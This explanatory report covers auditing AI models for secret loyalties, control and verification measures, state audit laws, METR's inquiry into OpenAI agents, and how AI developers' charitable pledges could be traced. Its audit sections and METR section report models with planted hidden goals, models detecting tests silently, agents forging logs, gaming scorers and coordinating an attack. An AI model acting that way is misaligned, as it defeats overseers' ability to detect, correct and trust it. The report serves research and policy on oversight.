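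The fastest team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same query, turned up the crucial documents equally well, so the result was weaker evidence for the value of examining a model's internals than it first appeared.

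The technique did help in a harder case, where the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for similar recipes would have found only recipes. The autoencoder showed that features about reward-model flaws were active, and the researchers confirmed that these features caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off.

Four teams are too few to prove that auditors need deep access, though the experiment is often cited as proof. If exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the training data. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that this team could only query the model, so its failure might also reflect its lack of access to the weights. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that real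 training data may not contain a few documents that explain the whole problem. The hidden aim was also not loyalty to a person.

### Have auditors got better since?

Automated auditors can now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up paper, describes an AI agent that found the hidden goal in the same challenge using tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability.

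Finding the goal without the training data remains difficult. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is accurate. With this tool and no training data, an auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

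*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another AI to write many different openings, which the model then continues as plain text. Secret loyalty was among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often missed.

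Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. This is some evidence that access to the weights is not always the most valuable kind of access. But the best tool still needed more access than a normal customer gets, since most chat products don't let users bypass the chat format.

Results also varied widely between models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models that were easiest to audit, but helped little on the hardest. A competent attacker would try to produce the hardest kind, so the success rate for a deliberate loyalty would probably be lower than 58%. Every model in the test had something to find, so the test didn't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

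In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to make models report on themselves. They trained a small add-on using hundreds of models whose behaviours they already knew, then attached it to unfamiliar ones. It scored 59% on the same 56 models, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, but this lead largely disappears against the 58.0% in the revised version of *AuditBench*. On a replica of Anthropic's 2025 model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the aim behind them. It also worked much less well when the model it was trained on already had the behaviour, which would be a problem if someone had tampered early in development.

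Shenoy and colleagues also give figures that allow a rough estimate of what a self-report is worth. Two models hid their abilities during tests, and with the add-on attached they admitted something of the kind in 33.0% of responses. Comparable models that did not hide their abilities made the same admission in 15.8%. An observer who started with a 10% suspicion should therefore rise to only about 19% after one such confession:

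(0.10 × 0.33) / (0.10 × 0.33 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

Further confessions from the same model would add less than the first, because they are not independent.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models with a secret loyalty that affected them only in particular circumstances. Black-box audits mostly missed this loyalty, and knowing who the beneficiary was helped the auditors only a little. Checking the training data worked better, although it produced more false leads as the harmful examples became a smaller share of the data.

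### Protecting a model while it is being built

Because a finished model is hard to audit, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to protect the whole process of building and using it, and they propose four kinds of defence.

**Infrastructure security** is meant to prevent tampering. Developers would limit who can change the weights and training data, keep logs that nobody can rewrite undetected, and require several people to approve important changes. They could also divide the work of filtering data between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

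**Data auditing** means filtering suspicious material out of the training data and recording where the rest came from. Developers can test a filter by planting examples it should catch. But training sets are so large that even a very accurate filter may miss enough to affect the model, and some harmful data looks innocent even to a checker who knows what to look for.

Model auditing tests both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running these tests at every saved stage of training, so that a sudden change in the results points to the period when something went wrong.

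**AI control** assumes that the other defences may have failed. The operator gives the model narrow tasks, keeps it away from sensitive systems, and watches its actions and reasoning for signs of harm. This can limit what a disloyal model does even if nobody has proved that it is disloyal. Whoever made the model disloyal might also have tampered with the monitoring system, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends getting monitors from a different source.

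Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe all four as underdeveloped. A developer that adopted them would give outsiders better evidence than a clean test result alone, but only if outsiders could inspect the logs and the chief executive could not switch the controls off.

### Is the audited model the one people use?

A developer could pass an audit with one model and then deploy another. The main protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file and used to identify it. If anyone changes even one of the model's billions of weights, the hash will almost certainly be completely different.

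The auditor calculates and signs a hash of the weights it tested. Whoever runs the model later calculates the hash of the weights on the servers, and the two hashes should match. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check while the model is in use, ideally through hardware that the operator can't override. Without that hardware, the auditor has to trust the operator to report the right hash. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each deployment, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the approved one.

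A match proves only that the weights are the same. A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could replace these instructions to activate a hidden behaviour. The auditor should therefore also record a hash of the system prompt, along with the software and tools connected to the model.

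Legitimate changes also make verification harder. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its hash even if it behaves almost identically. The auditor then has to test the compressed version or watch the developer make it from the approved one. Frequent updates make this expensive, and during training there is no fixed version to compare against.

### Can anyone prove that a loyalty is absent?

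Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties "serious but addressable". Their best argument is that a loyalty must have a beneficiary, which gives auditors a starting point they lack when looking for misalignment that nobody intended. An auditor can list the people, companies and states most likely to have tampered with a model, then compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats others like them. For example, the auditor could ask the model to assess the same corruption allegation against a president and against several other politicians.

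The objection to testing is that no number of tests can prove that a loyalty is absent. Suppose an auditor holds 3,000 realistic, randomly chosen conversations with a model and finds no favouritism. If favouritism occurred in one conversation in 1,000, the test would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be fairly confident that it is rarer than that. But if it occurred in one conversation in a million, the test would miss it 99.7% of the time. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, favouritism that rare would still affect about 100 of them daily.

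Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested, which is doubtful. Using its text-reading tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases in one safety evaluation, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary use. A model that can plan for its beneficiary might also be able to wait until a test is over before acting on those plans.

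Testing cannot prove whom a model serves, but governments already trust human officials after imperfect background checks. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the job. A clean audit might be enough for a model that drafts letters but far too little for one that controls weapons. Buying models from several developers would reduce the risk, because an attacker would have to corrupt more than one.

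The claim that secret loyalties are "addressable" is still mostly a prediction. The position paper's research agenda includes finding out how well existing defences work against them and whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it. Until researchers answer those questions, an auditor can report what it tested and what it didn't find, but it can't certify that a model has no secret loyalties.

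### Would a government look for loyalty to its own leaders?

A government has good reason to check whether the models it uses favour a foreign state or the company that made them, but much less reason to check whether they are loyal to its own leaders. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this leaves a serious gap in the United States, where every institution positioned to evaluate leading models for the government belongs to the executive branch.

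That branch also has great power over developers. It buys their products, grants or refuses export licences for chips, enforces competition law and decides which software agencies may use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company that wants contracts may guess what its evaluators would like to see and make its model favour the president without any official ordering it to. The evaluators' access to models could also help them shape how those models behave.

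This is an argument about incentives, and the Foundation gives no example of a US administration getting a developer to plant a loyalty in a model. Developers can also resist, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow some military uses of its models. But the lack of known cases is not very reassuring when everyone with the access needed to find one works for the suspected beneficiary.

The Foundation wants Congress to assign the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models and would publish its results where possible. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who asked for a hidden favour that the evaluator would probably find it.

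When the president's party controls Congress, congressional leaders may not want an evaluator under Congress to find a loyalty that helps their side. They would also have little reason to look for one that favours Congress itself. The Foundation suggests that independent researchers start now by testing the commercial models that congressional offices already use. But without the weights or training data, these researchers would have roughly the same access as the team that failed in 2025.

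## What can auditors and whistleblowers learn about who gives the orders?

Internal records and employees' memories hold the evidence of who inside a company or a government agency can direct its strongest AI systems, and what rules those people have to follow. For example, an engineer may be able to start a job with one command, or may need two managers to approve it. To find this out, an outsider needs either permission to look or someone inside who will talk. A share register shows who can appoint a developer's directors, and tests of a model may show whom it favours, but neither shows who can direct the systems or under what rules.

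### Which records would show it?

| Record | What it shows | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | Who can copy the weights, use unreleased models or switch off safeguards | Administrators who manage the accounts, and executives who can instruct them |
| Approval record | Who authorised a training run, a release or an internal use | Approvers who sign afterwards, or sign for someone else |
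| Log of internal use | Which account gave the model a task, and what the model then did | Administrators, people using someone else's account, and the model itself |
| History of the model's instructions | Who changed them, and when | Engineers who can edit the history or run a version they never recorded |

Like the records that chips could keep, these records identify accounts rather than people, so they can't show that a password was stolen or that an order was given in person. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing records that different people keep. If an account approved a training run while its owner was on a flight, someone else probably used it. A company that wanted to hide a large job would have to alter its own logs and get its cloud provider to change the bill.

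A model can also forge logs, and this has happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). All were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, a developer should keep its logs where neither the models nor the people whose actions are logged can change them.

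Companies publish little about who gives the orders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. That commitment is the closest to operational control because it covers programmes to detect insider threats and limits on which staff can access the weights.

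A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had no protections. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and they may have good reasons to keep some secret. A few of the 16 companies hardly develop models. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how well the companies guard their weights.

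### Do the new audit laws cover control, or only safety?

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

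The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

Three parts of the Act come close to the question of who gives the orders:

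- The framework must explain how the developer prevents insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased weights without authorisation.
- It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the developer must normally send the state a summary of these every three months.
- The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

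But the developer writes the framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. If the framework let the chief executive change a model's instructions without anyone else's approval, the auditor could still find that the company had fully complied. A rule against unauthorised changes also does little to constrain whoever has the power to authorise changes.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. It covers only cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that carried out a chief executive's secret orders would have human oversight and would not have escaped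 anyone's control, so the scheme would probably fall outside the definition unless it involved such a weapon. The Act also expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

From January 2027, the Act requires a large private developer to tell the state who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. OpenAI would have to list both its Foundation and Microsoft. For a listed company the threshold is 50%, so Anthropic may have nobody to list. Its founders' company casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters but has no claim on profits, and the Act doesn't specify whether votes alone count as an "interest". The state must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but not their ownership statements.

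An adverse audit carries no automatic penalty. If the developer has broken its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million over a first violation and up to $3 million over each later one. Anthropic took in about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to improve the supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to decide, by January 2028, how it will designate "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. It specifies that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

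Neither California law, as these accounts describe them, gives an auditor a right to see who commands a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a safety measure. An auditor could examine access rules if the developer agreed, because the law's definition of an audit includes internal controls needed to comply with state law. Developers have a reason to buy an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. For the same reason, they may want a favourable audit, which may not be a thorough one.

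### METR's six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a rare chance to study a developer's internal records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August 2026. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had thought and done, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another in a shared software store.

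OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and wanted each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the store and used it as a message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks that could not be solved as intended and were looking for ways to fool the scoring software.

METR could trace the orders in some detail. The agent that started the board posted a request for Hugging Face login details so that it could get a restricted dataset there. The next day another agent found two logins that worked. Meanwhile, a third agent had become a kind of manager. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this third agent.

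An access list or approval record would have shown which staff launched the evaluation, but not that the instructions to attack came from other AI agents. Future investigators may have to trace an AI system's orders through many agents to find the person who gave them, and they may not find one.

METR also tested whether OpenAI had given it enough data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. To defeat such a check, a company would have to remove matching entries from two large sets of records.

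For other facts METR relied on OpenAI's word:

- that the transcripts were unredacted, although METR noticed no sign of redaction
- that no critical step took place between 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the store, and 6 July, when OpenAI says it wiped the earlier messages
- that the model behind about 95% of the agents was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release
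- that nobody could question that model any longer, including OpenAI's own researchers

The scope limited METR's report more than the missing data did. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. Nobody asked METR to establish which manager approved restarting the experiments on 7 July or what that manager knew, so its report can't settle whether OpenAI put its mission first.

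METR also had little time for so much material, so it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't catch the assistants lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

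According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later inquiries to go further by tracing misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. That would reveal more about why a model acted as it did. To find out who was in charge, an inquiry would also need the managers' messages and approvals.

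OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR responded by stating on the first page that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report indicated otherwise. Such a statement is useful because a developer that insists on hiding something important must let readers know it has.

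One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR back. Another replied to similar complaints that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. The published findings were embarrassing enough to show that OpenAI did not turn the report into publicity, but they cannot show what METR would have written if OpenAI had no influence over it.

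### Promises to let evaluators in

An embedded evaluator would work inside a company continuously instead of arriving after an accident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having them regardless of what other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

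Anthropic's pledge has since become a little firmer. Mowshowitz reads its October share filing to mean that the company will host the evaluators whatever other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. A promise in a share filing exposes the company to more legal risk than one in an essay, but it doesn't prove that an evaluator has started work or would see anything beyond safety tests.

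For outsiders to check the pledges, each company would have to publish its agreement with the evaluator. The important terms are who chooses the evaluator, whether it can read approval records and executives' instructions to models, and whether it can publish without the company's permission. If the company can remove the evaluator at a day's notice, the evaluator should also have the right to announce its removal.

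The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but is weaker, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor of those controls could in principle examine who may direct a model, but only if the company instructs the auditor to do so.

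Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. In early October, Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An official who answers to the president may be able to get information from companies that others cannot, but he is badly placed to tell the public if the president is giving improper orders.

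Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments. They recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that it has been kept, and that companies report within a set time, such as six months. Under a six-month deadline, companies would have to report on the 2026 accord by late March 2027.

### What can an employee reveal?

Employees can reveal orders that were never written down and explain whether an approval was genuine or a formality. But most employees see only part of the company, some have grudges, and few can safely take documents home. A whistleblower's account is therefore most useful for identifying which records an investigator should demand.

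Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to state or federal authorities, or to people in the company with authority over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The list of recipients does not include journalists or the public.

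The same gap in the definition of catastrophic risk affects whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer learns that a chief executive has ordered a model to favour him secretly. The engineer would probably have to report it as a breach of the company's framework, or as a false statement about how the company was following it, rather than as a danger in its own right. The Act's whistleblower protections also might not cover the engineer's job, but the Act leaves in place an older Illinois law that gives some protection to other employees who report violations.

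Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system. An employee who uses it should get monthly updates, and officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter. The company may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. But if the chief executive is accused, the other officers who read the report still work for that person.

An employee also needs a remedy if the company retaliates. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois Act creates no private right to sue, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law. The Illinois Act also defines developers as people and nongovernmental organisations, so a government official who saw a minister or general misuse a model would have to rely on other laws.

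### How the four kinds of witness compare

Government institutes could also help check who gives the orders. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has technical staff and public money, and tests models before their release. But its access depends on agreements with developers, and it studies what models can do more than who commands them. It would also have a conflict of interest if its own government were suspected of giving the orders.

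| | Access | Who pays | What the public may see | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general may sue |
| METR at OpenAI, as a model for embedded evaluators | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits | Whatever OpenAI did not redact | No penalty; OpenAI decides what to change |
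| Government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to or the law requires | Taxpayers | Whatever the government and its agreements allow | The government may act, if it has the power |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job exposes | Nobody, and the employee may lose income | Little, unless officials act or the employee goes public | Officials decide whether to investigate |

### Are auditors lenient towards companies that pay them?

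Under the Illinois Act, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who reports problems may lose next year's contract. California similarly allows payment at market rates. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license verification organisations, but developers would still hire them.

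An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can ruin an audit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Gujarat already required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers took 473 of these factories and randomly assigned 233 to a new system:

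1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their auditors. Independent teams measured pollution again in both groups soon after the audits to find the true levels.

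Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. So of every 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report was almost worthless as evidence, because it lowered the chance that a factory was breaking the rule from 59% to 56% at best.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the difference came more from incentives than from character. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

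The researchers changed several things at once, so their main comparison cannot show how much each change mattered. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. There may also be too few qualified AI auditors for random assignment to make much difference, and those few may hope to work for the developers later.

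An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry. Illinois will give auditors as a group something close to that right, but each developer will still choose its own auditor.

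Some questions about control resemble the pollution measurements, because a second team can repeat the check and should get the same answer. The team can compare the access list with the accounts that actually work on the servers, or pick 50 large jobs at random and look for an approval dated before each one began. A state could choose the second team and charge developers a fee to pay for its checks. Illinois will charge developers a fee from January 2027 to cover the cost of running its Act.

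## Can promised money be traced to the people it was promised to?

Money should be easier to trace than orders. A payment normally leaves one record with the sender and another with the recipient, and an outsider who gets both can compare them. But AI developers have not yet paid most of the money they have promised to the public. Much of it is still in shares, and some is only an intention to give shares away later.

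A promise of money usually passes through six stages before anyone gains from it, and each stage needs its own evidence.

| Stage | Good evidence | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A published document with an amount, a date and a class of recipients | Whether anyone can enforce it |
| Sum owed | A formula, and audited figures to put into it | Who chose the definitions |
| Transfer | Matching records from payer and payee | Whether the money returns to the payer as purchases |
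| Intermediary | Accounts of what came in and what went out | Delays, fees and diversion |
| Recipient | Confirmation from the recipient, not just the payer | Whether this is the group the promise named |
| Use | Receipts, site visits, interviews | What the recipient would have bought anyway |

Good evidence that money passed through one stage proves little about the next. Even if a company publishes an accurate list of the charities it has paid, one of those charities may have left the money in the bank.

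### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

In early December 2026, news outlets reported on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which the New York Times had obtained. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that these figures make the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

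The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Foundation got this stake only at the end of October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring closed. Still, it shows how far apart the first and last stages can be. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that most of this wealth exists on paper and is not cash for grants. To turn it into cash, the Foundation must find buyers for shares that are not yet traded on a stock exchange. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, but Inside Philanthropy reports that the company had not decided when to do so. A listing would give the shares a daily price and many more buyers, though selling a large part of the stake at once would probably lower that price. The $26.8 billion of rights is further from being cash, because it depends on future growth in OpenAI's value.

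A rise in the value of the Foundation's stake helps nobody outside the Foundation until it sells. At the end of 2025, the stake was valued about $10 billion higher than OpenAI had valued it in October. That paper gain was about 250 times the year's grants, although part of it may reflect a different valuation method.

However, a shortage of cash is a weak excuse for giving very little, because selling 1% of the equity at the year-end valuation would raise $1.4 billion. A better reason to wait is that the shares may rise, which would let the Foundation give away far more in ten years than it could now. That may well be right, but the Foundation could make the same argument every year. Unless it sets a date for giving the money, an outsider can't tell whether it is waiting in order to give more or is reluctant to give.

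### A commitment of $25 billion and a pledge of $1 billion

In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to two broad purposes: curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for work on preparing society for AI's risks. It gave no time frame, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the money, and without a deadline it could spend nothing by 2035 and still not have broken its commitment.

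American law doesn't set a deadline either. It requires private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor, to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. Public charities have no such minimum, and Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still counts as one. If it became a private foundation, the 5% minimum on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year. The Foundation might also have to reduce its stake, because the law limits how much of a business a private foundation can own.

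The Foundation's next promise was more precise. On 24 March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that over the next year it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Taylor gave an amount and a date, but "expects" is weaker than "will", and "invest" may cover more than grants, although the Associated Press reported a pledge to "grant out" the money. The $1 billion also includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so adding the two together counts some dollars twice.

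The Foundation presents its small early grants as the start of rapid growth. Taylor wrote that it was quickly expanding, and named a chief financial officer and new heads for its health, AI resilience and civil-society work. The nonprofit's giving rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026, according to 凤凰网, it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The article gives no source for these figures. They presumably come from the Foundation, because no tax filing yet covers 2026.

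An approved grant may take years to pay. The Foundation has already kept its March promise, several months early, if "invest" means approve, but if it means pay, the Foundation has until late March 2027 to transfer the rest. Before this expansion, Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a first round of $40.5 million was "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". His objection is weaker against $1 billion, though that is still only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets.

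### How far outsiders can follow a grant

An American charity's annual tax return, Form 990, is the main public record of its transfers. OpenAI's return for 2024 lists $7,610,333 in grants out of $7,672,066 spent on its main programme. The remainder, about $62,000, suggests that the nonprofit ran almost no charitable programmes of its own. According to WTOP News, older returns show that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

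The form normally lists each American organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) used such records to identify a $950,000 research grant to the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. For organisations abroad, the form requires a region, a purpose and an amount, but not a name. The foreign recipients of a charity that promises to benefit all of humanity can therefore be much harder to trace than its American ones, unless the charity publishes their names itself.

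The return also arrives late. OpenAI's nonprofit filed its 2024 form in November 2025, and the 2025 form reached the press in December 2026. On that timetable, the public will get the 2026 figures around the end of 2027, months after the March deadline. Payments from January to March 2027 belong to the 2027 return, which may not appear until late 2028. A ledger showing when the Foundation approved and paid each grant would solve this at almost no cost.

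Some recipients are easy to identify. The OpenAI Foundation promised $50 million to community organisations in 2025, and 208 of them received $40.5 million that year, about $195,000 each on average. For the second round, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. A researcher could ask each one whether the money arrived. The recipients are all in the United States, though, so these two rounds are poor evidence that money is reaching the rest of the world. The Foundation has announced work elsewhere, including AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, but researchers would need to trace that separately.

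How the nonprofits use the money is harder to check, partly because the second-round grants are deliberately unrestricted. A food bank may spend its grant on AI training, rent or salaries. This is sensible for organisations that know their own needs better than a funder does, but it means no receipt can show a breach of the terms. Money is also interchangeable. If a charity was already going to spend $100,000 on software, a $100,000 AI grant may in effect pay for something else.

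A checker should also check how much of the money returns to OpenAI as payment for its products. The OpenAI Foundation says that recipients may choose any tool or none. That is the right rule, and invoices from a sample of recipients would help show whether they have that choice in practice.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that tax forms are poorly suited to judging OpenAI's mission. He thinks it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity. OpenAI could therefore do a lot of good while making very few grants, but it would need evidence other than tax forms to show this. Doing good through its product would also not fulfil a promise to pay $25 billion.

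### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that 5% of its stock would go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. Separately, Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy.

The company fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. Group accounts treat a company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business, so shares moved into the fund haven't yet left Anthropic. The transfer worth verifying is the later one, from the fund to an outside recipient. The fund may give to nonprofits or directly pay groups that AI harms, such as workers who lose their jobs, but it may not spend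 anything on political donations or lobbying.

Anthropic's stockholders still had to approve the plan when the company announced it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support. It was also unclear whether Anthropic would issue new shares for the fund, which would dilute other owners, and how the fund would turn shares into cash. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reported that Anthropic had promised to publish the details in the following months.

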